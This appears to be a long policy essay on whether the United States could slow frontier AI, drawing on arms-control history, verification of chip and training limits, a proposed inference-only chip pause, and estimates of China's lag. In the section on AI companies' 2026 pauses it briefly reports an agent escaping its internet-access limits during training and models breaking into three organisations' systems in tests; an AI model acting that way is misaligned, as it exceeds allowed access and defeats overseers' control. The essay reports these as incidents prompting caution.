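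Germline editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on, depends far less on rare equipment. Most countries with a policy on it forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though several allow research on embryos in a dish. A European treaty, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, forbids changing the genes of descendants, but China has not joined it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a third child followed. Colleagues condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody has credibly reported another such birth. But parents who carry a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos and choose a healthy one, so few people have needed editing. A better test of these bans will come if editing becomes safe enough to offer advantages that screening can't, which some American start-ups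 hope to achieve.

### The selection effect

The record looks less encouraging when the usefulness of each technology is taken into account. Bombs from balloons, blinding lasers and edited embryos offered little to the people who gave them up. Gas was of limited value against troops with masks. The submarine rules required states to give up something valuable, and they collapsed in the first war that tested them. States choose what to negotiate about and sign most readily when they give up least, so the share of past bans that held overstates the chance of successfully banning something that states badly want.

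The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because a ban that works stops people from finding out how useful the technology would have become. Bombing looked marginal in 1899, and blinding lasers may look marginal today partly because armies stopped working on them.

States have sometimes given up things of great value, but in the two clearest examples a substitute did much the same job. Refrigerator makers got another coolant, and West Germany and Japan got American protection in place of their own nuclear weapons. An AI ban is likely to need a substitute too, unless governments become frightened enough to accept a ban without one.

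They badly want frontier AI, as Trump's remarks about winning show, but they have less reason to want an AI system they can't control. Gao Wen and Amodei already want limits on systems that change themselves. But such limits concern how a system behaves or how fast research moves, which are much harder to check than whether an aircraft has dropped a bomb.

### Why inspection good enough to prove compliance is rare

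In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, when they could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply that way than through an arms race. They attribute this to the problem of inspection. An inspector who sees enough to prove that a state is complying may also see where its defences are weak. An agreement therefore needs a level of access that would reveal cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack. Sometimes no such level exists, and the two sides can't agree even if both would prefer a limit.

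They look for this problem in three cases: the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had got rid of most of his banned weapons, but to prove it he would have had to open up the security services that protected him. He had reason to fear this. American intelligence used the inspections to listen in on Iraqi communications, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of those services.

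The record of treaties fits this theory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major ones outside the nuclear field. These are the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which its members have abandoned. Nuclear weapons were easier to verify because satellites could count missile silos, and early agreements between the superpowers limited what satellites could count. But New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats its expiry as a reminder of how much arms control depends on politics.

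In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to technologies with civil and military uses. Almost every technology has both, so they attribute the failure of agreements to how hard it is for an outsider to tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and letting them see more exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread, so agreement is hardest under both conditions.

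A physical difference between civilian and military uses can help a prohibition hold, as it does with uranium. In the fuel for most power reactors, 3 to 5% of the uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a weapon typically needs about 90%. Inspectors can measure the difference, and they only have to check a limited number of plants. Vaccine makers and weapon makers, by contrast, can grow microbes in the same tanks, and the Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors.

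AI in general is close to the worst case for a prohibition because companies and armies use the same chips for many purposes, including running a chatbot, training its successor and planning an air strike. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, though narrower limits may be possible. The main candidates for limits that would slow AI research are large training runs, automated research and chips.

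### Training runs, automated research or chips

A ban on large training runs can set a precise limit, such as a maximum number of calculations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence soon, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training, ban dangerous AI research and keep today's safe applications available. Large runs are also hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for monitoring computing power because frontier AI requires it and outsiders can detect it at large scale.

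But the number measures less and less of what matters. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that laws aimed at huge pre-training runs would become less effective if companies got their gains elsewhere, for example by letting a finished model reason longer about each answer. Much of that shift has since happened, as computing power has moved from pre-training to post-training. A limit could cover post-training too, but a model in post-training spends much of its time attempting tasks, which from outside looks very like inference, the running of a finished model for its users. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to look closely at what the chips were doing, which raises Coe and Vaynman's problem again.

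*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, proposes as its simplest option for the United States a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power for inference, which avoids arguments over a threshold. The group, which forecasts how AI might develop, intends the pause as a stopgap until better measures are ready. An American regulator with access to American companies could enforce it, but China would need some other way to confirm that they were complying.

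A ban on automated research would most directly address what Amodei fears, but it would be the hardest to define. Engineers at AI labs already have models write and test code. A system that designs its own successor would count as automated research, but no measurement marks where assistance becomes automation. The Asilomar scientists managed with a fairly rough line because they published their results and knew one another's laboratories. AI companies keep their methods secret, and a foreign inspector who could judge how far a lab had automated its research would also learn how the lab had done so.

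According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to control the pace of automated research through international coordination. IFP wants the government to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying such limits, which is about as much as anyone could do at the moment.

Chip production comes closest to the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, reports that Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips and that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that do most AI computation. Some of these figures date from 2021, but the pattern has lasted. Three firms make the fast memory that sits beside the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial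 Superintelligence* (2025) adds that probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips.

For the same reason, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, judges that governments could halt production if they had to, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Inspectors can count the chips leaving a known factory without learning what any customer computes, so a limit on production is far less intrusive than a limit on training. Chips already in use are the difficulty. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold.

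### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 a team of 26 researchers published a plan that starts with computer chips. One of them, the computer scientist David Krueger, founded Evitable, an organisation that warns the public about AI. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) rejects the idea that AI is inevitable. He describes AI development as a multi-trillion-dollar investment in very sophisticated physical devices, which governments can therefore control.

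The plan is to stop making chips that can train new models and to make inference-only chips instead. During training, a model produces an output (the forward pass), a program measures the error, and the chips work backwards through the model to adjust billions of numbers, called weights. The chips repeat this a huge number of times and constantly exchange the results. Inference needs only the forward pass, with the weights fixed, so a designer can leave out or restrict operations that training needs. Methods for training with forward passes alone exist, but they are very inefficient for large models.

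The most extreme version builds the weights of one approved model into the chip. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, describes chips from the start-up Taalas that store a model's weights in read-only memory, which saves a lot of power. Such a chip can't run any other model or train one. It makes little commercial sense while companies replace their models every few months, but a pause would remove that drawback.

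Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who helped write the plan, set out the case for it in an op-ed in Mint. Governments would phase out old chips as new inference-only chips came into service, and countries would keep most of the economic benefit of existing AI. The inference-only chips would serve as a substitute, as the new coolant did. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research in internationally governed preserves.

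The plan also changes the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Permitted and forbidden uses look alike on today's chips, so an inspector has to watch the work. If the chips can't train models, the difference is in the hardware, as it is in the uranium, and what the owner says he is doing with them matters much less.

Much depends on the supply chain. Mint reports that only ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, that each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that the mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. Most of these choke points are in countries allied with the United States. China has one of its own in refined rare earths, which might reassure Beijing that it could respond if Washington broke the deal. But China would have to accept limits on the domestic chip industry it has been building so that other countries can't cut off its supply.

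The interim period looks like the weakest part, because producing the new chips would take time, and until then inspectors would have to find the old ones and check that nobody trained on them. Krueger says that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian says he is hopeful because expensive equipment leaves a long paper trail, and American businesses report it to the tax authorities to avoid losing large deductions. This is a good argument for chips in the United States, but a weaker one for chips smuggled into China, whose buyers had every reason to avoid a paper trail.

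Fithian's second argument is that the scale of training would make cheating hard to hide. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months at a site larger than Central Park. A cheat would have to run a fleet of that size for months while hiding its purpose, so a few missing chips would not matter and imperfect inspection might be enough. He concedes that the tools for verifying what chips are being used for are still in development.

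### When training gets cheaper

Fithian's estimate is for training in 2026. Training keeps getting more efficient, so cheating will take fewer chips over time. *The Closing Window* adds that chips nobody can track make this worse, because they leave more unmonitored hardware to train on. A limit on computing power that is safe when states sign it may therefore be far too loose a few years later.

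Suppose that a useful secret advance would today take a million chips, ten times Astra's fleet, running for several months. If the number of chips needed fell to a third each year, the advance would take about 37,000 after three years and 12,000 after four. If it fell to a tenth each year, the advance would take 10,000 after two. If the world has 20 million training-capable chips and governments find 99.9% of them, 20,000 remain missing. A good census could therefore be enough at the start but not for long. The percentage is Krueger's, and the other numbers, including the rates of progress, are invented. Gan (2026) adds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that growth in computing power during a pause also shortens the time the other side has to respond.

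Two things would slow this erosion. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a hidden stock shrinks if nobody can replace it, and the missing chips are unlikely to belong to one owner. Researchers also need computing power to test new training methods, so a pause would probably reduce the gains themselves, though it is unclear by how much. Models on inference-only chips could still suggest better algorithms, and people could still devise them. Scher and colleagues' agreement would also restrict some of that research, but it is much harder to define which research to restrict.

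Mint, which proposes the hardwired pause, accepts that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide. It makes the length of the pause, "a decade or more", depend partly on how fast training efficiency improves. It replies that the United States and China would be playing a repeated game, in which each has to expect monitoring and a quick gain from cheating may be smaller than the loss if the agreement breaks down. It cites the containment of nuclear weapons as a reason to try.

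The threat of punishment deters cheating as long as a cheat expects the other side to find out in time and be able to respond. Efficiency gains give a cheat less reason to expect timely detection. If a secret advance brought a decisive advantage, the other side would also be unable to respond. The argument is therefore least convincing to those who, like Trump, think that whoever wins AI wins everything. For someone who expects a breach to bring a modest and temporary lead, the argument is reasonable, and so is the comparison with CFC-11, where the violation was discovered and the agreement survived.

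The plan also assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing too. Fithian says that a superpower determined to continue openly would be much harder to stop, though suppliers could slow it down a lot. His co-author Wesley Holliday suggests in Nautilus that the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China, but their paper does not study that case.

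## What happened when one side held back alone

Holliday suggests that the United States could interest China by pausing alone for a while. That depends on premise 2, that the rival will go on whatever we do, being false. Governments have held back first several times, mostly with weapons, and their rivals responded differently. In one case, the rival matched the cuts within eight days. In another, the rival signed a treaty and secretly built the largest germ warfare programme in history.

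The order of events alone is weak evidence of how restraint affected a rival. The rival may have stopped because it already wanted to, or continued for reasons that no gesture could change. The cases also have the same selection effect as the bans. When a government decided against holding back, as the United States did over the hydrogen bomb in 1950, nobody found out how the rival would have responded to restraint.

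### Nixon and the Soviet germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. The sacrifice was small, since American officials doubted that germs were much use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

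In public, the Soviet Union followed the United States. It had insisted that any treaty cover chemical weapons too, but it dropped this demand in 1971, and both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that the text they agreed on left out the on-site verification and the ban on research that were in an earlier British draft.

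Soviet leaders secretly did the opposite. Their country had worked on germ weapons since 1928. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to start a far larger programme, based on genetic engineering, to between 1969 and 1971. CISSM puts the Central Committee's approval at the very end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, did much of the work, which included making plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

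It is uncertain whether Soviet leaders believed Nixon when he said the United States had given up germ weapons. American and foreign journalists watched the army destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. At mandatory briefings, the KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the Americans were still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was crude propaganda.

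Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over, because they saw the raw reports. This is an inference, since the archives are closed and none of the officers and officials who ran the Soviet programme has discussed it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. Many lower-ranking officers may have sincerely believed that the American programme still existed. Soviet military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for weapons.

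The United States had also made the false story easier to believe. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a study by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who found that American agencies ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s that implied the country had a secret biological weapons programme. The two historians call this "a horrendous mistake" and write that it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. They also think the false belief may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

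Disbelief probably wasn't the main cause, however. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to rebuild Soviet biology after decades in which the state had suppressed genetics. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. His ally General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ weapons programme, had to defend it against officers who thought it pointless now that the country had so many nuclear weapons. An American threat helped both men's case, whether or not it was real. Some of the Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought the weapons were meant for China, and Nixon's announcement had no bearing on China's intentions.

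Zilinskas adds a motive that is more awkward for anyone who favours restraint. A country can surprise its rivals with a weapon they don't know about and so can't defend against. When one side sincerely gives up a technology and relaxes, secret work on it may become more valuable to the other. Nixon kept defensive research going, which limited this danger but did not remove it.

If Nixon had kept the American germ weapons programme, Ovchinnikov would still have wanted money, the generals would still have worried about China, and Smirnov could have pointed to a real American threat. Zilinskas even suggests that the American decision may have strengthened the Soviet officers who wanted to get rid of germ weapons. The case supports premise 2, because the Soviet Union continued its programme, but it gives little reason to think that American restraint made that programme larger.

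The United States gave up biological weapons, which it hardly wanted, and kept its nuclear deterrent. The more serious problem was that the West learned the truth about the Soviet program only after a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders kept debating the cover-up while Britain and the United States protested. If China secretly continued AI research during an American slowdown, a delay that long in finding out would be far more dangerous.

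### Osgood's theory of small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood considered how a state could hold back first and get its rival to respond. Because distrustful rivals interpret each other's concessions as propaganda, weakness or a trick, he thought a single gesture would be easy to dismiss. He proposed a series of small ones instead, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

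A state that follows Osgood's advice announces each step in advance, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the rival to reciprocate in its own way. It takes the step on schedule, even if the rival has agreed to nothing. The rival should be able to see for itself that the step has happened. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If it tries to take advantage, the state resists firmly, but no more than it has to, and then returns to small steps. Osgood wanted the state to keep taking steps for some time without a response, because he expected distrust to fade slowly. The state would keep its nuclear deterrent throughout, so that no single step could put its survival at risk.

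GRIT therefore starts as unilateral restraint and gradually becomes conditional. Psychologists later found that players in laboratory bargaining games tended to get more cooperation back when they announced cooperative moves and then carried them out. But those players risked small sums and could see exactly what their opponents did.

Nixon's renunciation was a poor application of the theory. He announced it and carried it out, but in one large step, and burning stocks could not prove that there was no laboratory elsewhere. The deception campaign suggested that there was one. Nuclear testing is a fairer trial of the theory, because other countries can detect a large explosion from far away.

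### Four attempts with nuclear weapons

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States and Britain were about to start theirs. The United States and Britain went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. But all three countries had stopped by early November, as talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva. Without a treaty or inspectors, each refrained as long as the others did, for nearly three years.

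On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would end the moratorium, and it resumed testing two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States needed two weeks to resume testing underground and nearly eight months to resume in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union had evidently prepared before its announcement, while American readiness had declined. President Kennedy concluded that his country should never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

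The collapse had other causes besides the moratorium's design. The two sides were in a crisis over Berlin, where the wall had gone up earlier in August. Soviet weapon designers wanted to test new bombs, and France, which had never joined, had begun testing in 1960. Even so, premise 2 was false of all three countries for almost three years. Then one of them chose when to make it true, and the side that had stayed better prepared to resume testing gained most. An AI pause would have the same weakness if one country kept its training teams and chips ready while the other let them disperse.

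Kennedy tried a smaller step in June 1963. In a speech at American University, he promised the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet government stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

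The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a trial of ideas like Osgood's. It fits them well, because the first step was small, public and easy to check, and others followed. But Kennedy gave up very little. The United States had finished its latest series of atmospheric tests the previous November, and both countries went on testing underground for decades. Both also had strong reasons to stop testing in the atmosphere. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them eight months earlier, their citizens were worried about fallout, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China. Before Kennedy spoke, they had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. His pledge probably helped along a deal that both governments already wanted.

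Mikhail Gorbachev made a larger concession but got less in return. On 6 August 1985 he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, including those underground, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the moratorium several times while the Americans carried out more than 20 tests, and he ended it in February 1987. He followed much of Osgood's advice by making his offer in public, repeating it, and, in 1986, letting American scientists put earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site to confirm that testing had stopped.

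The Reagan administration replied that the Soviet Union had hurried through a set of tests beforehand, that secret tests would be hard to rule out, and that America needed its own tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones. More openness could address the concern about secret tests, but not the claimed need for American ones. Osgood's method is designed to overcome distrust, so it does little when a rival can see that the other side has stopped and prefers to continue anyway.

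In this case premise 2 was true of the United States, which would have gone on testing whatever Moscow did, at least until the Cold War ended. Gorbachev declared another moratorium in October 1991, and a year later Congress halted American tests. The American scientists had meanwhile shown with their sensors that outsiders could monitor a test site from inside the country, which weakened one argument against a ban. The 18 months without tests set back Soviet weapons development somewhat but did not noticeably change the balance of power.

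The largest and fastest response came in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships, and stand its bombers down from alert. He asked Gorbachev to do the same, and on 5 October Gorbachev did, adding some cuts of his own. Bush and Yeltsin each announced more the following January. Together the two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty. These measures became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

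Fear that Moscow would lose control of its nuclear weapons explains much of this. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, the Soviet Union was breaking apart, and nuclear shells were spread across republics that might soon be foreign countries. Bush acted alone because a treaty would have taken too long. The weapons had also lost most of their purpose, since there was no longer a Warsaw Pact army for American nuclear artillery to stop. American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all its promises, but without inspections they had no agreed way to check. Russia still has many more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States.

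In 1963 and 1991 the rival followed because it already had reasons to stop. In 1985 the rival had reasons to continue, and a gesture that gave up more and lasted longer achieved less. Osgood's steps can help two governments that would both like to stop but don't trust each other, but they didn't change what a rival wanted in any of these cases. How China would respond to an American AI slowdown therefore depends heavily on what its leaders want from AI, and less on American sincerity.

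### American limits on stem-cell research

Governments control nuclear tests, but much research is done by scientists who can look for money elsewhere. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Extracting them destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on stem-cell lines that already existed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, this limited federally funded scientists to 21 lines. Many of the older lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them a poor basis for treatments.

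Under Bush's rules, companies, charities and state governments could still pay for new embryonic stem cell lines, and federal money had never supported embryonic stem cell research before. But scientists had expected more federal support because the National Institutes of Health had invited funding applications in 2000, and many researchers saw the new rules as a restriction.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern estimated the policy's effect on American research. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list the National Institutes of Health had drawn up before the announcement, and counted the later papers that cited them up to 2007, separating American from foreign authors. Science was becoming more international anyway, so comparing only these two counts could mislead. They therefore did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way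 of switching genes off. That field also took off in 1998 and was just as fashionable, but it had no new restrictions.

The method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the gap between American and foreign scientists in stem cells with the gap in RNA interference, adjusting for the age of each paper and the year. In an invented example, the two groups start out even in both fields. A few years later, each writes 100 papers on RNA interference, but in stem cells the Americans write 62 to the foreigners' 100, a shortfall of 38%.

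The shortfall was 35 to 40% of expected American output, mostly between 2001 and 2003. American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at the top 25 American universities made up nearly all of the lost ground, while those elsewhere did less well. The shortfall was also smaller for papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners than for purely American ones.

*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an article in The Scientist, argues that the restriction increased stem-cell funding worldwide by mobilising states, companies and donors. But state money can't explain much of the early recovery. New Jersey was the first state to hand out research funds, in December 2005, and even in 2007 most of the promised state money had not arrived. Private donors acted quickly. Harvard began raising money soon after the announcement, and Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding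 roughly matched public funding in the years that followed.

Foreign rivals continued their research. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support in the hope of gaining an advantage, but they spent much less than the United States, and few countries changed their policies radically in response. The study could not measure how the American limits affected any particular country. It also counts only work that built on the early papers, so it would miss a completely new line of research.

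Premise 2 was true in this case, yet the lasting harm to the American position was modest. The same numbers are discouraging for anyone who wants to slow AI, because scientists got around the restriction within a few years. The restriction worked by withholding public money, but most frontier AI research is privately funded. To slow it, a government would have to limit what companies may do as well as what it funds, and stop them from moving the work abroad.

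### The AI companies' pauses in 2026

AI companies have now held back too, though for weeks rather than years. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, recounts that OpenAI discovered how good its Astra model was at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. In September an agent in another training run got round the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

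Altman says that slowing down put OpenAI at a real disadvantage, and Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. Rodriguez estimates that a month's pause now lets competitors get about a month ahead, but that they would get much further ahead if their AI could do all their research. Thousands of copies, working day and night, might then do several months' work in that time.

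OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. xAI and DeepSeek released new ones in August, and in late September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. But companies prepare such releases long in advance, so the dates don't show whether anybody trained faster or slower because OpenAI had stopped. OpenAI restarted its big training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. According to Rodriguez, the testers had told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

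These pauses are weak evidence about premise 2, because no company offered its pause as a step for rivals to match. Each company stopped when something in its own models alarmed it, and started again when it thought it had dealt with the problem. Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators, which OpenAI promised to match, was more like one of Osgood's steps. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, recommended something similar. But Anthropic and OpenAI both fell short of their promises. Zvi reports that the labs have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, because they have trade secrets to protect.

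Amodei calls his theory of why companies copy one another's good behaviour the Race to the Top. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead the other companies to overestimate how much it matters.

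OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their written rules to make their restraint depend on what competitors do. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and under the new version it would pause only if it had a significant lead.

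Anthropic's change shows that even a company founded on caution came to accept premise 2 about its rivals. It doesn't show that the premise is true, because Anthropic had never stopped all frontier development and watched what the others did. The company also had an obvious commercial interest in dropping the promise. The change is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in November that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", since he did not make stopping conditional on having a lead.

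None of this applies easily to the United States and China. Customers can move to another company in days and researchers in weeks, so a company that pauses alone may suffer sooner than a country would. If the US government slowed every American lab at once, it would protect each from its closest competitors, most of which are also American. But a government may fear for its country's survival, not just lost money, and demand far better proof than a company would that its rival has stopped.

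American companies also answer to the same courts and Congress, which could make them all stop together. Nobody has that power over both the United States and China. Companies find it harder than governments to keep secrets, because their employees change jobs and talk to friends at other labs. The Soviet Union could close whole institutes to outsiders and keep scientists quiet for nearly two decades.

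## What a rival would do if the leading country slowed

Premise 3 is that the rival would catch or pass the leader within the time that matters. If the United States slowed, this would depend on how hard China tried and how fast it could progress with fewer new American models to learn from. Chinese companies describe their aims differently from how Chinese officials do, so it isn't obvious how hard China is trying even now.

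### What China wants from AI

Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, says it wants to build superintelligence. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a roadmap in which AI first learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He described artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, as only a beginning. His last stage is the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to limit.

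DeepSeek also aims to build AGI, though it got the idea from America. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who thought DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI. A national plan called AI Plus calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of an article in *Foreign Policy*. It isn't clear what the percentages measure.

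Published plans can't rule out a secret project, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed. Spending is better evidence. When Chan testified, Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. That doesn't look like an all-out effort, although a chip shortage also limits how much a country can spend on chips. Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so they could change if the shortage eased.

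Even so, if the United States stopped, Chinese labs would most likely continue at about the speed their chips allow, while the government kept the option of pushing harder. Chinese factories and hospitals need good models too, and Beijing is not holding Alibaba back. Premise 3 then depends mostly on how fast those chips let the labs go.

### How far behind Chinese models are

"Months behind" can refer to the raw lead or to catch-up time. The raw lead is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. People usually quote the raw lead because catch-up time is a forecast that depends on chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research. Premise 3 is about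 catch-up time, but nearly all published estimates are of the raw lead.

The most careful estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capability score for each model. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 152 and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 145. Epoch then measures how long Chinese models take to match earlier American models' scores. The lag has averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14.

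Other estimates are close to this. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a study by the UK's AI Security Institute that found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, but the study covers only cyber tasks and compares only downloadable models with the best closed ones. By late November, Ahmed (2026) expected the gap to widen, perhaps to nine months, as the United States restricted distillation and the renting of chips (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

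Epoch dates each model by its public release, which probably makes the American lead look too small. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead. Many people in Washington would still find the adjusted lead uncomfortably small because, as Qian observes, they judge China by much more than test scores.

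Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, doubts that a single number can describe the lead between the United States and China. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, he points out that some users need a capable model that they can run on their own machines without the developer's permission. For them, Chinese models are ahead, because the best American ones are closed. His point about usefulness is fair, but pacing is about the most dangerous capabilities, and the United States leads in those.

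### How much of China's speed comes from America

For pacing, the size of today's gap matters less than how it would change if the United States slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, people and data. The rest comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, training materials sold by American suppliers, and the use of American models as research assistants. Some of what China gets from the United States would shrink if American labs produced less to copy.

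The best-known estimate of how much China gains by following comes from the think tank IFP, as ChinaTalk explains. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP used evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments to estimate that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months match the observed gap. ChinaTalk thinks China gains somewhat more from following, because a lab that waits a few months can also buy the same datasets and training tasks for much less.

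Saif Khan, a technology policy researcher quoted in the Hindustan Times, likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. In its report on pacing, IFP similarly puts the added lead at about seven months, but its figure is an estimate by the American industry, which wants protection from distillation.

The estimate depends on how one counts compute. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so by IFP's figures each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. Parrack puts the advantage of one leading American lab over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 times, which is less than two doublings. By IFP's rule, that gap alone would produce a lead of just under six months, leaving little to be explained by distillation. Chinese labs publish many of their methods and release their models, so they do benefit from one another's compute, and the true ratio is probably between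 3.5 and 16.

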